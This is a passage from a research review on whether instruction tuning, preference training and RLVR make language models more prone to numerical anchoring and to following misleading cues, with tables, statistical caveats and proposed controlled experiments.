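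Owusu and Feldman then tested what predicts a large shift. They measured a model's confidence, which they call certainty, as the probability of its most likely answer under the control prompt. Across all six models, distance was about 0.04 smaller when certainty was one standard deviation higher. Once they had accounted for certainty, the error of the model's original estimate made no detectable difference (p = 0.48). A training stage that raised a model's certainty in its wrong answers could therefore reduce anchoring without making the model more useful.

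High anchors had more effect than low ones in nearly all models and at nearly all levels of certainty. The table shows how much larger the distance was with a high anchor, and how often the average estimate moved toward the anchor.

| Model | Extra distance with a high anchor | Moved toward a low anchor | Moved toward a high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.056 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama Instruct | 0.035 (not significant) | 64% | 78% |
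| Llama distilled | 0.023 (not significant) | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen base | 0.046 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen Instruct | 0.128 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen distilled | 0.025 | 74% | 90% |

The choice of anchors may partly explain why high anchors have a larger effect. The anchors came from experiments on people, so the high and low ones may not be equally far from a model's own answer. In one question from the same dataset, the true value is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49, so the high anchor is almost twice as far from the truth as the low one.

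Both base models moved toward the low anchor on 92 per cent of questions, but the tuned Qwen Instruct did so on only half, no more often than expected by chance. Owusu and Feldman suggest that in such cases the distance may reflect general instability, with the extra sentence changing the answer in no particular direction. Such a change is a contextual bias but not anchoring.

The distilled Llama model kept the base model's consistency with low anchors. It learned only by imitating written answers, so supervised fine-tuning can preserve this consistency. Llama Instruct's preference-based training could explain its lower figure, but the two models also learned from very different examples. The distilled models are also at a disadvantage on this test because they were trained to reason at length before answering, and the test scores their immediate answer.

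### Two separate effects of tuning

Tuning can change both the average amount of anchoring and how strongly anchoring depends on confidence. Owusu and Feldman's most prominent finding about tuning is that this dependence was stronger in Instruct and distilled models than in base models. For each standard deviation increase in certainty, the distance fell by 0.012 in base models, 0.084 in Instruct models and 0.066 in distilled models. The slope for base models was not statistically different from zero.

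A steeper slope doesn't mean less anchoring overall. Suppose the distance at average certainty is 0.20 for a base model and 0.25 for its Instruct version, and each has the slope just given.

| Certainty | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In this example, tuning reduces the effect of the anchor when the model is confident and increases it otherwise. Whether tuning helps overall would depend on how often users ask questions the model is unsure about.

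The evidence for steeper slopes is also thin, because the hundreds of measurements in the analysis came from only two models at each stage. Owusu and Feldman's separate regressions for each model don't consistently show steeper slopes. For Llama, the slope is about the same in the base model (−0.055) and the Instruct model (−0.053), and slightly steeper in the distilled one (−0.066). For Qwen, it is much steeper in the Instruct model (−0.084) than in the base model (−0.023), but slightly flatter in the distilled one (−0.017). These separate slopes deserve little weight because each model has only one certainty value per question, and the regressions also fit a constant for every question. The constants can absorb all the differences between questions, including any that certainty causes, so the data can't determine a unique slope.

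Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models' slope looks weak in the combined analysis because the two models' confidence is on different scales. The scoring may contribute to this difference, because it averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens to avoid penalizing long numbers. For example, "79" is one token in Llama 3.1 but two in Qwen2.5. If one answer's total log-probability is 2 higher than another's, the odds are about 7 to 1 when each answer is one token. When each is two tokens, averaging halves the difference and the odds fall to less than 3 to 1, so the same preference looks weaker in Qwen.

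*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* gives the clearer numbers for the average effect of tuning. In its multiple-choice test, the average shift toward the anchor grew after tuning in three of four comparisons, and on another measure anchoring grew in all four. The table shows how much the anchor raised the score of its own option relative to the correct one. These are raw scores, so the figures are changes in log-odds. On that scale, an ideal unbiased reward would leave the gap unchanged.

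| Model | Low anchor, base | Low anchor, Instruct | High anchor, base | High anchor, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.28 | 3.69 | 2.29 | 7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.41 |

The anchoring effect roughly tripled in Qwen and grew four- to sevenfold in Llama. This is the strongest sign in these comparisons that post-training increases anchoring, but part of the growth could come from a change in the scale of the models' scores. If tuning tripled all of a model's scores, the anchor's effect would triple along with every other difference between options, and the anchor would have no more influence relative to real evidence than before. Dividing each figure by the typical spread of the model's scores under the control prompt would show how much growth remains after correcting for scale.

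The Instruct models also went through every stage of post-training, and a tuned model's answers can depend on whether the prompt uses its chat format. Neither study can show that human feedback caused the increase.

### Does confidence protect a model, or is it arithmetic?

As in the reward calculations above, the same change in log-odds moves the probabilities less when one answer is already very likely. If there are only two possible answers, and an anchor always lowers the log-odds of the model's favorite by 1, the favorite's probability falls less when it starts out very high.

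| Probability of the favorite before | After | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 |
| 70% | 46.2% | 23.8 |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 |

The anchor is equally strong in every row. With two answers, the shift in the last column equals the total variation distance, so by this measure high confidence would appear to protect the model from the anchor even if confidence had no effect on how the model processes it. Accuracy would make no difference either, because the calculation depends only on the probability of the favorite answer.

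The same arithmetic could produce the steeper slopes after tuning. The shift hardly changes with confidence between 50 and 70 per cent, but falls steeply between 80 and 99 per cent. If the base models' confidence was mostly in the lower range and the tuned models' mostly in the upper one, a regression would find almost no slope for the base models and a steep one for the tuned models, even if the anchor were equally strong in both.

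The finding is still useful to someone who relies on a model's estimates, because confident answers do move less. Owusu and Feldman describe resistance to anchors as a property of how concentrated the probabilities are. But the result can't show that tuning taught models to use their confidence to resist anchors. To test that, a researcher could repeat the regression with changes in log-odds instead of changes in probability. If confident models still shifted less, the arithmetic wouldn't fully explain the result.

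### Favorite answers from stage to stage

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning concentrates a model's answers, using all four published stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and sampled 30 answers to each. They counted a request as biased if the model gave the same answer at least 20 times.

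The share of biased requests rose from 17.8 per cent for the base model to 35.8 after SFT, 46.2 after DPO and 51.5 after RLVR. The requests contain no misleading number or hint, so this share measures how often a model repeats a choice, not how far it moves toward an anchor. The increase shows that answers to open requests became more concentrated at every stage. By the arithmetic above, that alone would make the visible shift from a given anchor smaller on questions where the model had become very sure of its answer.

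Vo and colleagues also asked each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if the model's favorite answer usually stays the same in these settings and shallow if it doesn't. Deep biases grew only from 9.8 per cent of requests in the base model to 12.6 per cent after RLVR, while shallow ones grew from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. So the later training stages mostly added favorites that depend on the setting.

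Rewording a prompt can change the setting it describes, which can give a model a good reason to change its answer. For example, a model could reasonably pick one number for a raffle ticket and another when asked to "choose a random number". A strong dependence on wording is therefore not always contextual bias, and paraphrases that keep the setting the same would be a better test for it.

Tuning doesn't always increase repetition. When asked for a random number, the base model answered 1 every time. After SFT, it answered 42 in 73 per cent of samples, and Vo and colleagues found a training example in which the assistant picks 42. They could trace only a small fraction of the favorite answers to a single training example.

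The first increase, from 17.8 to 35.8 per cent, may partly reflect the format of the prompt, because the researchers gave the base model a question-and-answer template that the tuned models didn't need. The 10.4-point rise from SFT to DPO is more informative because the model was already tuned and went through only one further stage. It is the only result among these studies that isolates the effect of preference-based training. However, it comes from one model. DPO can also use preferences generated by other models, so the rise isn't necessarily an effect of human judgment.

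### Documents in the middle of the prompt

Tuning had a more favorable effect in an older test of whether models neglect parts of their context. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Most models did best when it came first or last.

MPT-30B and its instruction-tuned version both did worst when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. The gap between the best and worst positions fell from nearly 10 percentage points in the base model to around 4 after tuning. The tuned model was more accurate at every position, so the smaller gap wasn't due to lower accuracy at the ends. These results don't support the idea that instruction tuning might teach models to favor early text because developers usually put the instruction at the start of the prompt in fine-tuning examples.

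The same test compared Llama 2 base models with chat versions trained with both SFT and RLHF. The results depended on model size.

| Llama 2 model | Pattern in the base model | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Favors the end of the prompt | Much the same |
| 13B | Favors both ends, with a 20-point gap | Favors both ends, with a 10-point gap |
| 70B | Favors both ends | Much the same |

Accuracy improved greatly after tuning, but the effect of position stayed about as strong in the 7B and 70B Llama 2 models. In the 13B model, the accuracy gap between positions halved. Human feedback may not have contributed to this improvement, because the chat version combines supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, and MPT-30B improved in a similar way with instruction tuning alone.

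## Training experiments that isolate the cause

The Llama 2 chat models differ from their base models in more than human feedback, and so do most other pairs of released models. To measure the effect of one difference, researchers have to change only that difference. They usually do this by retraining the model with one part of the training changed. They can also replace part of one model's internal computation with the same part of another's and check whether the behavior changes.

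Researchers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds, because the seed affects the result by setting the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned one base model on the same data with three different seeds and got anchoring scores of 0.14, −0.03 and 0.02. If the base model had scored 0.05, the first run would suggest that tuning strengthens anchoring, and the second that it removes it.

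### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether cognitive biases come from the base model or from the examples used to tune it. They used two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and two instruction datasets. Flan turns more than a thousand standard language tasks into single questions with answers, while Tulu 2 consists mostly of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5 already had a version tuned on Flan, and OLMo had one tuned on Tulu 2. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset separately, which they call cross-tuning, and used three random seeds per combination to produce twelve models.

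If the instruction data cause the biases, the two base models should show similar biases after tuning on the same data. If the base model causes them, its biases should stay much the same whichever dataset it is tuned on.

The tests covered 32 biases. Thirty of them, including anchoring, came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, with 1,000 test cases each. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides what percentage of a resource to allocate. The anchored version adds a preliminary question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" The score is the rise in the answer divided by the larger of the two answers. A model that chooses 50% without the anchor and 60% with it scores 10 ÷ 60, or 0.17. Unlike the anchoring index, this score does not account for the distance to the anchor. Itzhak and colleagues count a score within 0.088 of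 zero as no bias.

| Base model | Tuned on | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu 2 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Tulu 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

When trained on the same data, T5 scored 0.07 to 0.14 higher than OLMo on average. Changing the data moved the average by only 0.03 or 0.04, and in opposite directions for the two base models. So the base model seems to matter more, but scores vary too much between seeds for a firm conclusion from anchoring alone. A t-test of the six T5 scores against the six OLMo scores gives a p-value of about 0.08.

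The evidence is stronger across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They added the two original tuned models, for a total of 14, and measured how well different groupings separate the points. For each model, the silhouette score is

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b,

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means no separation.

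Grouping the models by base model gave an average score of 0.104, against 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the base-model score was statistically significant, and it was still low. Two models with different bases were on average only 12 per cent further apart than two with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was 4 per cent. When the researchers used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, both groupings were significant, with scores of 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, so the instruction data also had some effect.

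The pattern recurred in six models that other groups had built by tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This check is less controlled than the main experiment, but it helps with one weakness. The main experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while the six outside models were fully tuned. LoRA may still have understated the effect of the data in the main experiment. The original Flan-T5 had an anchoring score of 0.33, well above all three LoRA versions tuned on Flan, though it was also trained on far more examples.

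Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. But their experiment compares tuned models with each other, so it can explain why those models differ but doesn't show whether tuning makes them more biased. They give no anchoring score for either untuned base model.

In their belief bias results, both base models scored close to zero on valid arguments (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, regardless of the tuning dataset. The base model determined the direction of the bias, but the bias appeared only after tuning. This result fits better than the phrase "planted in pretraining" suggests with *Instructed to Bias*, which found stronger biases in tuned models.

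Differences attributed to pretraining could also come from model size or architecture, since OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in training text. All twelve models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of human feedback.

### How long the tuning lasts

A single training run can also serve as a controlled experiment if researchers test the model at intervals, because only the amount of training changes between tests. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) did this in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, testing Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B during instruction tuning on three datasets. They measured how often each model answered from the prompt when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Some tests used altered biographies of real people or passages about invented world events. Others asked the model to finish a famous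 saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

During fine-tuning on Tulu, Llama 2's average reliance on the prompt rose from 30 to 60 per cent, then fell to around 35 per cent. On the invented world events, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before declining. Scores on standard tests of math, knowledge and reading kept improving long after the decline began. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training examples once, which makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely cause of the decline.

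The apparent effect of tuning therefore depends on when the researcher stops. Reliance on the prompt doubled at its peak, then fell almost to its starting level, so comparing only the base and final models would show almost no effect.

Goyal and colleagues explain the decline by distinguishing two kinds of training example. In one, the model needs the passage to answer. For example, the passage describes Emmy's love of playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. In the other, the model can answer from memory, as when the passage and question are about Einstein.

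The balance shifts during training because examples with higher loss have more influence. Training minimizes the loss, which for each example is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that early in training this probability is 10 per cent for Emmy and 50 per cent for Einstein. The losses are 2.3 and 0.7, so the Emmy example has more influence, and the model learns to read the passage. Later, the probabilities are 95 and 80 per cent, and the losses are 0.05 and 0.22. The Einstein example now has more influence, and the model can reduce its loss by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues derive this pattern mathematically for a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions.

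They also tested simpler explanations. The decline remained when they removed training examples whose facts overlapped with the test, so memorizing those facts during tuning didn't cause it. It also remained when they trained only on examples that came with a passage, so it didn't depend on examples that required only recall.

These tests count following a false passage as success, so the decline could reflect neglect of the prompt or healthy skepticism. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) suggests that skepticism explains part of the difference between released base and Instruct models. In three model families, the Instruct version rejected a short, unsupported false statement more often than the base model did. When the false claim came in a coherent passage, both versions followed it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Neither study tested an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result. A model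 that doubts unsupported claims may still be influenced by such a number, which makes no claim.

The prompt's format matters too. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models were worse at using text from the user when the prompt included the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that few examples in three tuning datasets depended on text from the user. The researchers suggest that this teaches models to give that text less weight.

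### How chat format distorts comparisons

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that prompt format can even reverse the apparent effect of tuning. They used multiple-choice questions and added a cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. There were four main types:

- The user suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is B."
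- The prompt contains a fake earlier answer from the model itself.
- The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
- A worked example shows the same question with the wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues define a model as "caving" when it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option when the cue is present. They also measure susceptibility, the increase in the cued option's probability, which can detect shifts too small to change the answer. None of the cues is a numerical anchor, though a suggested answer plays a similar role.

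The table gives the share of questions on which each model caved. Each comparison between a base model and its tuned version uses only questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
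| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make four of the six models cave much more. In plain text, which base models can read, tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six. OLMo 2 instead caved more after tuning, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers rather than option-letter probabilities.

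The chat-format figures are misleading because most of the base models rarely answer correctly in that format. Llama's comparison has 173 usable questions in plain text but only 40 in chat format. A base model that gives much the same answer whatever the prompt contains will be right by luck on some questions, and it will never abandon those correct answers when the cue is added. It then scores zero because it isn't responding to the question, not because it resists the cue.

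Plain text makes the comparison fairer, but people don't use tuned models that way. The results also reflect all of post-training at once. They count against the view that post-training as a whole creates cue-following, but one stage could still increase it while another reduces it.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

To find out what makes a model follow cues in chat format, Gupta and colleagues tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. They tested it on 400 questions with cues that had misled Meta's Instruct model. The base model chose the cued option about 21 per cent of the time before tuning and 86 to 94 per cent afterwards, depending on which 200 examples it had seen. A model with full supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples chose it 80 per cent of the time. Even 200 programming examples raised the base model's rate to 81 to 91 per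 cent.

These percentages are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which another model had caved. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the briefly tuned model and the fully tuned one both had a susceptibility of 0.47. The briefly tuned model was also less accurate than the fully tuned one, so some of its caving may come from weaker knowledge.

Learning to answer in chat format therefore seems to be enough to bring out cue-following there. The examples included no human comparisons and showed nobody giving in to a wrong suggestion. Human feedback isn't necessary for the behavior, though it could still strengthen it.

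The model can partly pick up the format without any training. When the researchers put eight ordinary exchanges, marked as chat turns, before the question, the base model caved on 46 per cent of the questions it could answer. When they wrote the same exchanges without the chat roles, it caved on none. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it rests on only 41 test items built from 11 questions.

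Whether tuning increases cue-following overall can depend on the measure. On the unselected questions, the base model reading plain text chose the cued option 83 per cent of the time, while the fully tuned model in chat format chose it 68 per cent of the time. But the cue raised that option's probability by 31 percentage points in the base model and 47 in the tuned one. The base model probably spreads its probabilities more evenly, so a smaller change can switch its answer.

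### Attention heads that predate tuning

Each attention layer contains several heads, which process the prompt in parallel with separate weights. Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads that carry a cue's effect by replacing one head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from the same prompt without the cue. If the model returns to the correct answer, that head contributed to the switch away from it.

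In three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of the eight most important heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the caving across the four cue types. Replacing those of eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The cue types shared important heads. In two of these models, replacing the outputs of heads chosen using three cue types reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the caving on the fourth. In the larger Qwen2.5 14B, replacing the outputs of the top eight heads reversed only 44 per cent.

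To test whether tuning had built cue-following into these heads, the researchers copied some of their weights from the base model back into a tuned one. Caving hardly changed, from 80 per cent to 81 or 82. The heads still received input from tuned layers, so the test can't rule out an effect of tuning elsewhere. Copying the first twelve layers from the tuned model into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21 to 90 per cent. Tuning seems to change the heads' input more than the heads themselves.

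This mechanism may be specific to multiple choice. On open-ended questions where the user stated a wrong belief, replacing the circuit's attention heads reversed only 16 per cent of the caving in Gemma 2 2B and 7 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Numerical anchors in open-ended estimation questions may well work through other parts of the model.

### The last stage of training

Two families of open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. Their versions from before and after RLVR are public. Gupta and colleagues compared these versions on the same questions, in chat format.

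The table shows the change in susceptibility in percentage points. The milder cues range from a third party's passing guess to a plain opinion. The extra cue types are ones the researchers hadn't used to find the heads.

| Model | Milder suggestions | Four standard cues | Extra cue types | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | +7.5 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +7.4 | +5.3 | +3.6 | +11.6 |
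| OLMo 2 13B | +1.5 | +0.9 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 2 32B | +3.1 | +3.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Tulu 3 70B | −0.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception, Tulu 3 70B, isn't very informative because its final training stage barely changed its weights. The relative change was 45 times smaller than in the 8B model.

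The 13 tests come from five pairs of models, and both model families come from the same institute and use closely related recipes, so the tests aren't 13 independent confirmations. Comparing a model with its preceding checkpoint also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training of any kind. A control run with random rewards would separate them.

The final stage is RLVR, so the increase can't come from raters who liked agreement during that stage. The increase shows that removing human preferences from the reward doesn't guarantee less cue-following, but none of this is evidence about human feedback.

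The increase does not hold for every way of answering either. In the tests above, the model answered immediately, while RLVR usually trains a model to work through a problem first. Gupta and colleagues also let Tulu 3 8B reason before answering. The table shows the share of questions on which it caved.

| Questions | Answer | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Immediate | 79% | 90% |
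| Arithmetic | After reasoning | 19% | 1% |
| Knowledge | Immediate | 88% | 96% |
| Knowledge | After reasoning | 63% | 65% |

On arithmetic, the RLVR model followed the cue more than its predecessor did when it answered immediately, and less when it reasoned first. A model that can recompute the answer can check the cue against its own result. On knowledge questions, reasoning helped less, and RLVR made no clear difference once the model had reasoned. The comparison covers one model, and the usable questions may differ between its two versions.

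### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a change in attention caused the increase in susceptibility after RLVR. They gave the same prompt to the DPO and RLVR versions of the model and recorded the attention weights in six middle layers. Then they reran one version, replacing only its attention weights in those layers with the other version's.

The result is the fraction of the difference between the two models that the swap removes. Suppose a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 20 percentage points in the DPO model and 26 in the RLVR model. If running the RLVR model with the DPO model's attention lowers its increase to 22 points, the swap has removed 4 of the 6 points, or 67 per cent.

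For suggested answers, swapping attention between the DPO and RLVR models transferred 72 to 73 per cent of the difference in susceptibility in Tulu 3 8B and 61 to 62 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. The DPO model became more susceptible when given the RLVR model's attention, and the reverse swap made the RLVR model less susceptible. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct. This is causal evidence that much of the final stage's effect passes through attention in the middle layers, though the tests used only 57 and 54 questions.

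Gupta and colleagues set pass marks in advance and list thirteen that their experiments missed. The most relevant required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much as any control set outside the circuit's main layers. In Tulu, some random sets moved 63 to 74 per cent, about as much as the middle layers. These sets all included layer 17, which contains a head that passes the cue's effect on to the answer. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets without this layer, and every set moved less than 30 per cent. That supports layer 17 as the explanation, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results and tested it on the same questions.

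The results also missed the rule for a less direct test, in which the researchers scaled one model's attention to the cue until certain heads matched the other model's. They expected this to move at least 60 per cent of the difference in all four cases, but in one it moved 51 per cent. The misses weaken the claim that the change is confined to a few layers more than they weaken the claim that attention accounts for much of it. The researchers kept their own log of the rules, and no outside record shows when the rules were set.

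### The preference stage and the choice of recipe

*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports only one comparison of a model before and after DPO. The comparison uses Zephyr, which was built on Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Susceptibility rose by 4.9 points after DPO, but the change wasn't statistically significant. With 100 questions, the plausible range is from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11, so the test can't rule out an effect larger than most of those from RLVR. Zephyr's preference data also came from a language model's ratings rather than people's.

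The full training recipe may affect susceptibility more than any single stage does. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B start from the same base model. On questions that both answered correctly, Meta's model was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model, a gap about twice the largest increase that RLVR produced in Tulu. Tuning the same base model can therefore lead to different levels of cue-following, but this comparison can't isolate which choice made the difference, because the two developers used different examples, preferences and rewards.

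### What a reward for success can reinforce

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied reinforcement learning in a much simpler world, where they could calculate the best use of the evidence exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In one, a key normally opens a chest 80 per cent of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. If the lock changes in a share v of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

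v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

With v at 5 per cent, this probability is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. The hammer is the better choice above about 44 per cent, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two, almost exactly matching the calculated probabilities. After training with a reward for winning, they chose it 10 and 77 per cent of the time. The models relied less on the evidence when it was weak and more when it was strong enough to justify a switch. The same reward can therefore make a model more or less responsive to its prompt, depending on which response usually wins.

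The reward failed when the right choice was too rare at the start. The algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes the better attempts more likely. If no attempt uses the hammer, the model can't learn that the hammer works. When the original games showed the correct switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became less likely to try it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded.

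The same limit could apply to anchoring. Suppose a model answers a question ten times after seeing a misleading anchor. If two answers ignore the anchor and are correct, RLVR can reinforce them. If all ten follow the anchor and are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Reward-based training would then help most on questions where the model already ignores the anchor sometimes. This is an inference from a study of small models in an artificial game, where the failed key was real evidence. The study did not test irrelevant numbers.

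### The missing test of human feedback

None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of RLHF on numerical anchoring, though such a test may exist. The controlled experiments involve supervised tuning, RLVR or cues in multiple-choice questions, and the tests with numerical anchors compare released models that differ in several ways.

A direct test would start with a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers would train a reward model on people's comparisons of paired answers, then use it to tune several copies of the starting model with different seeds. For a control group, they would repeat the process after randomly shuffling the labels that mark which answer people preferred. Both groups would get the same amount of training, but only the first would learn from human judgment. Before and after this training, each model would answer the same estimation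 questions with and without a number from a slot machine in the prompt.

A version that needs no new training is already possible with Tulu 3, because its supervised, DPO and RLVR checkpoints are public. Running the SynAnchors questions on all three would show whether anchoring changes at each stage. It would not isolate the effect of human feedback, because Tulu 3's preference data came mostly from a language model acting as judge.

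Either version of the experiment should separate questions that raters can check from those they can't. On checkable questions, the observed shift toward the anchor could shrink just because training had raised the model's confidence in the right answer. A change on questions raters can't check would be better evidence that training had affected the response to the anchor itself.

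## Methods aimed at reducing the bias

Developers can try to reduce anchoring without knowing which training stage causes it. The easiest methods change only the prompt. Others retrain the model on specially made examples or change how a reward model learns from people's comparisons. A method can make the right answer more common without making the model less sensitive to the anchor, and only a test with a control prompt can distinguish these two effects.

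### Changing the prompt

In 2024, Lou tested five prompting strategies on questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like share prices and the weather. Every prompt included a fact, such as last Sunday's temperature. The anchored prompts also included a low or high prediction from someone connected with the game. Lou used the twelve questions that had such predictions and ran each prompt 30 times.

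Four of the strategies were instructions to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on the answer and correct it. For each question, Lou reports the difference between the average answers after the two predictions. Dividing this by the difference between the predictions, then averaging over the twelve questions, gives the following anchoring indices.

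| Strategy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of these strategies lowered the index by more than about 0.01, and three of them raised it by 0.07 to 0.11 in GPT-4o. On one question, when the models were told to ignore the predictions, each model's average answers still differed by exactly as much as the predictions did. That instruction described the prediction as an expert's, which may have made the prediction more persuasive.

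The fifth strategy, showing GPT-4 both predictions at once, seemed to work much better. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 without a prediction and 10.07 with both. When it saw only one prediction and reasoned step by step, its average was 13.52 after one and 8.73 after the other. Comparing against these step-by-step averages overstates the improvement, because they differ by 4.79, while the averages for the same two predictions with the plain prompt differed by only 2.03.

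Two anchors can cancel out even if the model follows both of them. Suppose the control answer is m, the anchors are a₁ and a₂, and each anchor moves the answer a fraction w of the distance toward itself. If the two effects add up, the answer is

m + w × (a₁ + a₂ − 2m).

The second term is zero whenever m lies halfway between the anchors, however large w is. If a model's control answer is 60 bridges and w is 0.3, anchors of 20 and 100 move the answer down by 12 and up by 12, so the model still answers 60. Anchors of 100 and 120 move the answer up by 12 and 18, so the model answers 90.

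Lou's results follow this pattern. GPT-4's answers stayed close to the control on the eight questions where the control answer lay between the predictions, but not on the other four. On one of those four, the control answer was 6, the answers after each prediction alone were 9 and 11.7, and the answer after both was 10.

GPT-4 may also have relied on the fact in the prompt when the predictions disagreed. In a question about the temperature in Ottawa, last Sunday's figure was 68°F and the predictions were 60°F and 76°F, so repeating the fact and averaging the predictions both give 68°F. Either way, the strategy is hard to use, because choosing anchors on both sides of the model's own answer requires already knowing that answer.

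Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The five anchoring questions, taken from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ask for management decisions that have no correct answer, so the test measures only how far answers shift from those given to the control prompt. All seven models' answers moved toward the anchor, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale.

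Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. Kraishan counted the reasoning tokens each model used, because the requested limit predicted this poorly. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, while DeepSeek-R1 usually exceeded the lower limit. Claude's use rose with the limit, from none to an average of 620 tokens, but its anchoring did not reliably change. Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off within Claude and GPT-5.1, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than the comparison between different models in SynAnchors. However, five questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

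Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The shift was smaller on all five questions, but only by an average of 1.5 points out of about 16, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Counting improvements across only five questions cannot settle the matter, because all five results would point the same way, up or down, about 6 per cent of the time even if the instruction had no effect. Even a real reduction of this size would have little practical value.

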